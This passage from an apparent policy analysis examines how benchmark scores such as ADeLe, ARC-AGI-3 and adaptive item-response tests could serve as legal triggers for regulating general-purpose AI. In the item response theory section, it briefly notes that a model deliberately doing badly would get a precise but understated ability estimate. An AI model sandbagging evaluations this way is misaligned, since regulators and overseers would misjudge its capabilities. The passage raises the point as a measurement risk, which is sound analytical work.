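The ordinary average, which *A Definition of AGI* also uses, makes P look slightly more general than Q, although P can hardly learn anything. Requiring a pass in three of the four domains doesn't help, because it ignores how badly the model did in the fourth. A single zero is even easier to miss with ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% in total and 0% on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for every domain alongside the total.

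The problem may be smaller in ADeLe than in the table. A question that needs level 4 in reasoning may also need level 4 in learning, so P would probably fail some reasoning questions too, which would lower its reasoning score. The 15 models in the trial also had fairly even profiles, which is why the choice of average hardly mattered. But they were all similar language models. A regulator will sometimes have to judge a model unlike these, and the choice of rule could then determine the outcome.

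In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that an ordinary average is wrong for AGI because strength in one faculty can't make up for the absence of another. Fourati instead calculates $M_p$ for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from what Fourati gives as 58% to 24%.

These stricter scores are very sensitive to how one treats a zero. The geometric mean of any profile containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, 0.0001%. GPT-5's published profile, which has a zero for memory storage, then has a geometric mean of about 15%. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would give 39%, even though the difference between 0.0001% and 1% is too small for any memory test to detect. If a new version of GPT-5 scored 30% on memory storage and the same as before on everything else, its ordinary average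 would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%.

The score also depends on the level at which the strict rule is applied. GPT-5 scored 70% on on-the-spot reasoning, with a zero only on adaptation. Fourati shows that a weighted geometric mean of the parts would reduce this to 19%. Every ability has parts, and a model is likely to fail at some of them, so a strict enough rule applied at a fine enough level would give almost any model a score near zero.

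Fourati offers some outside support for GPT-5's score of 24%. Versions of the model scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the ARC-AGI-2 scores and the 24% measure different things and need not match.

Fourati's main point seems right for deciding whether someone has built AGI. A system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation is not the equal of an educated adult, however good it is at mathematics. When a law uses the score to impose duties, though, a stricter score means that fewer models are regulated. Under the harmonic mean, Model P escapes regulation despite being extremely capable in three domains out of four. A developer could even exempt a strong model by disabling one ability that its customers rarely use. This is harder to do under the ordinary average, and there is little reason for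 a law about dangerous strengths to exempt a model for having a weakness.

### Whether the list is still fixed

ADeLe avoids some of the problems of a fixed task list. Officials can add new questions, rate them with the existing rubrics and keep the same cutoff, whereas FrontierCode needed a new cutoff when its tasks changed. They can also retire leaked questions. One of ADeLe's scales rates how unusual a question is, which helps show whether a model succeeds only on familiar material. That rating is an estimate, because the rater can't see another model's training data.

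The top of the scale already needs new questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above. The score of 5.33 for o1, a model from 2024, comes partly from extending the curve past the hardest questions. This hardly matters for a cutoff near 4, but it would matter a lot if officials used ADeLe to compare today's leading models.

The list of abilities is more rigid than the list of questions. Burden and colleagues left memory out of their four domains, so a model that, like GPT-5, has no long-term memory storage could get full marks under any of their rules for combining scores. The full version of ADeLe doesn't cover images, sound or robots. It would also be of little use for assessing the protein model ESM3, which cannot read ordinary sentences.

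Zhou and colleagues, who created ADeLe, reply that the list can grow. They call it a catalogue, number it version 1.0 and expect to add abilities, including ones related to safety. In *ADELE technical blog*, they also defend choosing the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from test results, as a principal component score does. They note in their paper that two studies used the same statistical method on language models only months apart and found different underlying factors. A chosen list is at least more stable, because it changes only when people decide to change it.

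That is a fair defence of ADeLe as a scientific tool, but each addition could change whom a law covers. If officials added a fifth domain in which both o1 and o1-mini scored zero, the ordinary average would fall from 5.33 to 4.26 for o1 and from 4.44 to 3.55 for o1-mini. With a cutoff of 4.0, o1-mini would no longer count as general-purpose. Officials could avoid this by making a new domain an additional way to qualify instead of including it in the average.

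Psychological theory also leaves room for different lists of domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains Hendrycks and colleagues use to measure AGI with the 16 broad abilities in one version of a theory of human abilities, and finds that the ten omit six physical or sensory abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from the same theory and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability. A system with a perfect mind but no body could score 100% on the ten-domain scale but at most 50% on the five-domain one.

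*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sums up this criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues base their ten-domain definition on a theory of human cognition that they can't revise to suit themselves, which is a real advantage over a list that a company or a legislature makes up. But they still choose the weights, how to adapt the tests to machines and how to add up the results. They largely concede this, describing their equal weights as one of many reasonable options and leaving the alternatives to future work.

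A theory of human abilities may also not suit machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so averaging a person's scores loses little information. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Zhou and colleagues try to allow for such differences by not assuming that people and AI systems share the same structure of abilities.

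### A declaration with no test

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a trigger for AGI that relied on an expert panel rather than a score. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

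A panel can consider any evidence, including abilities that nobody thought to list, and a developer can't train a model to score just below a threshold. But neither company could predict the panel's decision. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an earlier report that the two companies had considered defining AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, which an accountant could have checked, though it would have been a poor measure of intelligence.

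The clause is no longer in force. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, then dropped both on April 27, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The companies were also renegotiating other terms, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that the panel was unworkable. Still, they replaced a judgement about AGI with fixed dates, which are much easier to plan around.

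A legislature could not copy the October clause unchanged. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, because the declaration could end some of Microsoft's rights, and the panel was there to prevent a premature declaration. If a law imposed duties on AGI, a developer would have a reason never to declare it, and the panel would have nothing to verify. The EU's version avoids this by letting its scientific panel issue an alert on its own initiative, after which the Commission decides. Hernández-Orallo, who helped create both ADeLe and the four-domain framework, reports an appointment to that panel. The panel therefore has a member who understands the method very well but, having helped create it, should probably not decide whether the Commission adopts it.

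## The ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues give learning only about a tenth of the weight in their definition of AGI, while François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, would give it nearly all. Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-coded knowledge. A program built this way can be superhuman at Go and still be unable to learn noughts and crosses. Chollet therefore proposes measuring how efficiently a system gains new skills.

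### Chollet's definition

The formal definition combines four things:

- The scope is the set of tasks over which someone wants to measure the system.
- Prior knowledge is whatever the system already knows that helps with a task.
- Experience is the amount of practice it gets.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from the ones it practised on.

Leaving out some weights, the intelligence of a system over a given scope is then

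$$I = \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{skill reached}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

Suppose two systems become equally good at a card game, one after 1,000 hands and the other after a million. They would get the same score on a skill test, but Chollet's formula gives the faster learner a far higher score, provided both started with similar knowledge.

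No regulator could apply the formula directly. Chollet defines its terms using algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a job, and no general method can find that program. Someone also has to choose the scope, so the definition leaves open which tasks matter. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's ideas, one speaker doubts that this kind of efficiency is all people mean by intelligence but finds it hard to deny that it is one sign of intelligence, and a legal trigger requires only that weaker claim.

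The ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute for the formula. The tasks require very little knowledge and provide very little practice, so differences in scores should mostly reflect differences in the ability to learn.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released with the 2019 paper, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell of the result correct. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the others stay empty. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as "object" and "inside".

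Language models did poorly on the puzzles for years, but a program could solve some of them by trying combinations of ready-made operations. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles this way. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format, dropped many of the puzzles that such programs could solve, and often combined several rules in one puzzle. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes to solve one from the second.

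ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. In the game tu93, for example, a player has to work out that the coloured cells form a kind of maze and how to deal with guards and moving patrols. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. An AI model plays the same game but receives each picture as a grid of numbers.

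The designers also had a rule for deciding whether a game was new. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If the separate programs took 200 and 300 lines, a joint program of 250 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar. This is about as close as anyone has come to a definition of "new task" that a statute could adopt. But the rule only compares the games with each other, so it can't establish that nothing similar was in a model's training data, which is what regulators would most want to know.

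### Hidden games and human players

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private, and the foundation uses them for its yearly competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

A trigger would have to use the hidden games, because a program can get 100% on the public ones by replaying moves that people made. The foundation released such a program to show how little a public score means.

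The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the published game logs to estimate the average tester's score on the public games at 48%. If a law applied to systems with "human-level" results on this test, the drafters would have to say whether they meant 48% or 100%.

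### Scoring the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting moves. For each level, the baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If the AI takes $a$ moves, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for systems that do better than people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 carries 1/15 of the weight and level 5 carries 5/15. The total is the average over all the games.

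In an invented game, the baselines are 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40 moves. An AI completes the first four levels in 10, 40, 20 and 60 moves and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 100%, 25% and 0%, and the game score is

$$\frac{1(1)+2(0.25)+3(1)+4(0.25)+5(0)}{15} \approx 37\%$$

A simple count of completed levels would give the AI 80%. Because of the squaring, a model that finishes every level of every game but takes twice as many moves as people do scores only 25%. To reach 50%, it can take at most about 1.4 times as many. Penalizing extra moves this heavily makes sense in a measure of how efficiently a system learns, but less sense in a law concerned with whether a system can cope with the unfamiliar at all, since a slow learner that always succeeds eventually may be just as dangerous.

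A statute that adopted the formula would also need to resolve an inconsistency in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. The text caps the score for a level at 115%, but the equation squares the 1.15, which gives a cap of 132%.

Only moves in the game count toward the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can reason for any length of time, or run its own simulations, without losing points.

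### How fast the scores rose

In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that May that o3 scored only 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 test. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on that test, according to ARC Prize's results list, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November.

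ARC-AGI-3 went faster still. These are scores on the hidden games with the standard test setup:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

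With an adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The foundation set 85% as the bar for its grand prize on the earlier versions. If a test counts as largely solved at that score, ARC-AGI-1 took about five years to reach that point, ARC-AGI-2 took no more than 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 took a little over five months with the adapted setup. No model in the table has reached 85% with the standard setup.

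New tasks protect a test from memorised answers but not from saturation. Once a model can learn this type of task, it can learn new examples of it too. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, scores 87.5%, the same as o3's most expensive run. If a legislator impressed by o3 had set a trigger at 80%, it would now cover models like Qwen3.8-27B.

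Scores can also rise faster than regulators can respond. Suppose a law had set its trigger at 50% on ARC-AGI-3. The best model was at 1.5% in June, so officials could reasonably have expected to have years to prepare, but a model would have reached the trigger on 2 September. A developer that tested during training would have known sooner, but a regulator would have had only about eight weeks between the first score above 5% and a score above 60%. By comparison, the European Parliament and Council get at least three months just to object to a changed threshold.

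ARC Prize, the foundation that made the test, was also surprised. It writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win. Instead, a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person, and one that doesn't makes no progress. At maximum reasoning effort and with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This pattern probably helps explain the jumps, because a model's score on a game rises from almost nothing to nearly full marks once it grasps how the game works.

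A much lower cutoff, such as 5%, would give more warning, and GPT-5.6 would have set off the trigger in early July. But a model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, with human efficiency, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. First levels are tutorials, and the designers accept that a player pressing keys at random will sometimes get through them. A score of 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn much.

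For now, ARC-AGI-3 separates models well. Of the 19 entries on ARC Prize's list that have an ARC-AGI-3 score, seven score 72% or more and the other 12 score 35% or less. Any cutoff in between would pick out the same seven, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. ARC-AGI-2 can't separate models this way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on that test, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may come from the setup, which the list doesn't state. ARC-AGI-3 may not separate models for long, because smaller models caught up quickly on the earlier versions.

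### The effect of the test setup

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model playing the same hidden games in two different setups. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same plain interface and has to write down any information it will need for later moves. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the game's history when it gets too long.

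OpenAI had pressed for these features in July. Its engineers found that the official setup deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters and discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The foundation replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether the foundation had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had. Since September, the foundation has reported both kinds of score because, it says, they measure different things.

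Both sides have a point, but a law needs one number. The scores for four leading models are:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapted figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list and is almost certainly from that setup. The Gemini scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's December results. A cutoff of 60% would exempt Gemini 4 Argon on the standard setup but cover all four models on the adapted one. Sources differ even on the standard score for Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz gave 79% in November and Faisal gives 81.2%, so a cutoff of 80% would fall between them.

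Developers can also set how much a model reasons before each move. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting, with three of the six settings below 50%. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six. A regulator would probably get more consistent results from a setup that lets models perform at their best, because a setup that limits them lowers scores more for some settings and companies than for others.

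Outsiders can raise scores much further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games with this software, compared with 13.3% with the official setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's. A law with a cutoff of 50% would have covered the model only when it ran with the outside software.

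The foundation keeps such software off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people helping it. Some evidence supports this policy. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had built after studying other public games. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the software, so what the researchers had built into it helped with some games but not all.

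That is a good rule for a scientific test, but a law has to deal with what people can do with a model, including by building software to help it. A reasonable compromise would count every feature that a developer offers to its ordinary customers, including those in the adapted setup, and exclude software written for the test. Officials should still expect some models to prove more capable after release than they appeared in testing.

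A legal trigger would also give companies a reason to argue for test setups that lower their scores. In July, OpenAI wanted the setup that gave its model a higher score. If a score of 30% had brought new duties, it would have had good reason to defend the official setup instead. The standard setup also changes over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a change in June to the default instructions, which now explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward. A law that referred to "the standard setup" would have to specify which month's version applied.

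### When the format becomes familiar

The hidden tests contain only new puzzles, but all of a familiar kind. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. After training on millions of these attempts, a model no longer needs to learn much on the spot to solve the hidden puzzles.

The foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test gives colours as numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. Yet the model's written reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much this affected its score.

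In response, the foundation changed the format completely and made most of the games private and unlike the public ones. It also refuses to list systems built specifically for the test. But it can't inspect the training data of commercial models, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the foundation will discount deliberate preparation only "to the extent possible". Players had completed more than a million games by May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so the new format is no longer unfamiliar either.

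Systems built for the test create another problem for regulators, because they can outscore much more general models. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition. o3 scored only 3%, although it could write software and answer questions about medicine. A trigger that relied on ARC-AGI-2 alone, with a cutoff of 30%, would have covered the small model and missed o3. Regulators could avoid this by applying the test only to models that already qualify as general-purpose by some other measure. They would then still need a separate definition of a general-purpose model, which the novelty test could only supplement.

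### Whether grid puzzles say anything about danger

Chollet's tests deliberately leave out language and outside knowledge, which makes them fairer tests of learning but also means they don't cover pathogens, hacking or persuasion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader concern that a definition tied this closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

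The foundation answers that the games isolate what real work demands of an AI agent: coping with novelty and ambiguity, planning and adapting. There is some support for this. The foundation credits ARC-AGI-1 with identifying the arrival, in late 2024, of models that reason before they answer, and such models went on to change how people write software. A law that treated a sharp rise in scores on the test as a reason to examine o3 more closely would have picked the right model at the right time.

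A trigger set at 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics, when its official score on the test was 7.8%. The model could also win at Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game that came out after its training data ends, and learning an unfamiliar game is close to what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure. The low score seems to have been due mainly to the test setup, but a regulator looking at the official score would not have known that.

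Researchers disagree about what a low score means. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that models have no trouble reading the grids, because they can win when given the right software. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs the scores. If that is right, a model that plans very well could fail the test because it misreads the grids.

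High scores also need careful interpretation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score. The foundation, which tested the model, disagrees. It had said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, unlike most of the world. Had OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft still been in force, a panel would have had to choose between the two conclusions.

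### Spending

A system can often score higher by using more computing on each task. For example, o3 gained 12 points when it used 172 times as much. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the three tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by a factor of more than 1,000. A score is therefore incomplete without the budget used to reach it, and a law that relied on scores would have to set a budget.

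The foundation deals with this by plotting each score against its cost. As of July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The foundation still published the results of GPT-6 Astra's best standard run, which cost $26,098, and its best adapted run, which cost $18,817 (about $475 and $342 for each of the 55 games). The limit keeps comparisons manageable, but it would be awkward in a law because, applied strictly, it would have left the strongest model of the time without an official score.

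More spending doesn't always bring a higher score. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and cost $49,791. That was a little over half the score of its best run, for nearly twice the money. A model that doesn't understand a game presumably makes more moves, and each move adds to the cost.

Costs also fall quickly. Entries in the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 competition have had a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. The winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and Faisal notes that the winning programs are open source and run offline. A result that is expensive now may soon be cheap, which gives officials a reason to set a generous budget when they test a new model.

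### ARC-AGI in law

None of the laws described so far names an ARC-AGI test, but the ARC Prize Foundation has taken an interest in policy. Its blog lists recommendations for the US AI Action Plan from March 2025 and a statement on the plan from July 2025.

The adaptability criterion in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is the closest fit in existing law, and an official could cite an ARC-AGI-3 score under it today. Because the annex sets no pass marks, the Commission could consider the test's setup, budget and age in each case, and switch to ARC-AGI-4 when it is released. The foundation plans to release that version in early 2027 and focus it on inventing new ideas. A fixed cutoff on ARC-AGI-3 would need replacing around then, less than a year after the test came out.

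## Adaptive tests and newly written questions

Officials who wrote a test like ARC-AGI-3 into law would need a steady supply of questions, because old ones leak or become too easy. An adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far, needs far fewer questions to place a model above or below a cutoff, but it doesn't help if the model saw the questions in training. Newly written questions protect against leaks, but a score of 70% on this year's questions may not reflect the same ability as 70% on last year's.

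### Item response theory

Adaptive tests usually rely on item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam designers developed for people. A percentage score counts every question equally. Item response theory also takes into account which questions the test-taker got right. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly is

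$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

This is called the two-parameter logistic model. It uses the same curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but assigns a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$ to each question instead of each benchmark. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. An AI model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% with a discrimination of 1 and 92% with a discrimination of 2.5.

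Some questions reveal more about a given model than others. Asking a strong model to add two and two is a waste of time, since everyone knows what will happen. Statisticians measure a question's usefulness by its Fisher information:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

A question gives the most information, $a_j^2/4$, when the model has an even chance of getting it right. Information from separate questions adds up, and the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the total.

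### An adaptive test in four questions

In an invented example, the legal cutoff is an ability of 0. The evaluators begin by assuming that models have an average ability of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Every question in their bank has a discrimination of 2.5. The test then runs as a loop:

1. Pick the unused question with the most information at the current estimate of ability.
2. Record whether the model answers it correctly.
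3. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far, with a 95% interval.
4. Stop if the whole interval is on one side of the cutoff. Otherwise, return to step 1.

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | Estimated ability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.00 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.53 | −0.84 to 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.90 | −0.28 to 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.63 | −0.26 to 1.52 |
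| 4 | 0.6 | Right | 0.82 | 0.02 to 1.63 |

After the fourth answer the interval no longer includes 0, so the test stops and the law covers the model. Real exams are much longer because their questions are usually less discriminating. Checking the interval after every answer also makes it more likely that a few lucky or unlucky answers will end the test early, so designers set a minimum length.

The number of questions depends mostly on how close the model is to the cutoff. If a model is a distance $d$ away and the bank always has a question of the right difficulty, the test needs roughly

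$$n \approx \frac{4}{a^2}\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2$$

With a discrimination of 2.5, testing a model half a unit from the cutoff takes about 10 questions, and testing one a tenth of a unit away takes about 250. With a discrimination of 1, the closer model takes over 1,500. Adaptive testing therefore saves the most effort on models far from the cutoff. For a borderline model, a fixed test using only questions near the cutoff would be about as precise as an adaptive one. There is more reason to use adaptive selection if a law has several tiers, or if officials don't want every company to see the same questions.

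Adaptive testing does not solve the problem of leaked questions. If the third question had leaked and the model had answered it correctly from memory, the estimate would have jumped to 1.23, with an interval from 0.16 to 2.30, and the test would have ended there. One leak barely changes the score on an ordinary test of 500 questions, but it can help decide the result of an adaptive test because so few questions are asked.

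### Results on language models

Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on six language models, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each from different points in its training. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They compared adaptive tests with the usual shortcut of drawing questions at random and reporting the percentage correct.

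The table shows two kinds of error. Rank error is the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another meant to measure the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score went up and down between successive versions, relative to its overall rise.

| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
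| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions ranked models nearly as well as 500 random ones. More than half of that gain came from scoring with item response theory, which cut the rank error to 14.1 even when the ten questions were random. Adaptive selection, rather than the scoring, made the scores steadier. With 500 random questions, the new scoring alone made them fluctuate slightly more.

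These results matter for a capability trigger because the researchers tested models during training. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have required monthly tests, which are easier to justify if each takes 100 questions instead of MMLU's 14,000. A steady score also matters, because a noisy one could cross the cutoff one month and fall back the next without any real change in the model. When the researchers let the test stop once it was precise enough, it needed about 20 questions early in one training run and more than 80 midway through.

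The method also avoids many faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, strong models do no better on the question than weak ones, so its discrimination is low and the test rarely includes it. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test. A regulator would still need engineers to audit a coding test, but they could use the statistics to decide where to look first.

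Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a system called ATLAS, which asks many fewer questions without losing precision, and a study of medical knowledge in 38 models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same loop to safety benchmarks, which are more relevant to a law on dangerous systems. However, the mathematics assumes that the model is answering as well as it can, so a model that deliberately does badly will get a precise estimate that understates its ability.

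### A nursing exam with legal effect

To get a nursing licence in the United States, applicants must pass the NCLEX, an exam run by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). The exam has been adaptive since 1994, so courts and regulators have had three decades to get used to a test that can give every candidate different questions. According to WHCA's summary of Washington State's new rules, an applicant who fails four times must take an approved preparation course before trying again.

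According to NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), the computer looks for questions that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, but it must also follow a published plan for how much of the test covers each subject. For registered nurses, between 13% and 19% of questions must concern drugs and related treatments. An adaptive test used to trigger regulation of dangerous AI abilities would need a similar rule. Otherwise, most of its questions could come from whichever subject had the questions that best separate stronger models from weaker ones, leaving the other subjects almost untested.

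The exam can end in three ways:

- **Confidence.** Once the candidate has answered a minimum number of questions, the computer stops as soon as it is 95% certain that the candidate is above or below the passing standard.
- **Length.** If the candidate reaches the maximum number of questions, the computer ignores the 95% rule and compares the final estimate with the standard.
- **Time.** If time runs out, the computer uses the final estimate, but a candidate who has not reached the minimum number of questions fails.

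*NCLEX-RN Passing Score 2026* (Chen, 2026), a guide for candidates, gives the minimum as 85 questions for registered nurses and estimates that 85–90% of exams end under the confidence rule. The length rule is a sensible way to deal with the rest because it guarantees an answer, even though a borderline case may come down to luck.

A legislator could not copy the time rule, however, because a developer facing a trigger, unlike a nurse, would usually prefer a fail. If an unfinished test counted as a fail, a developer could avoid its duties by having the model answer very slowly, so a law would have to treat an unfinished test as crossing the cutoff. It could also exempt a model only when the whole interval is below the cutoff, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. In the four-question example, that rule would have covered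 the model from the start, and the developer would have had to keep testing to get it exempted.

Retakes raise a similar problem. NCSBN lets candidates take the exam up to eight times a year, at least 45 days apart, and the computer leaves out any question that a returning candidate has seen. A developer can record every question its model receives, so officials would have to leave out every question that any of the company's earlier models had seen. At 85 questions per test, a bank of 1,650 would last one company 19 tests, or 19 months if it tested one model a month.

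### Why AI models are harder to calibrate on

The computer needs a difficulty estimate for each question before it can choose a suitable one. NCSBN gets these estimates by including new questions in real exams without counting them towards the result. Candidates can't tell which questions these are, so they have good reason to try. *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years* (Gorham and Reynolds, 2005) reports that each new question went to at least 400 to 500 candidates from a reference group of US-educated people taking the exam for the first time. The exam uses a simpler model in which all questions have the same discrimination, so calibration has to estimate only one number per question, its difficulty.

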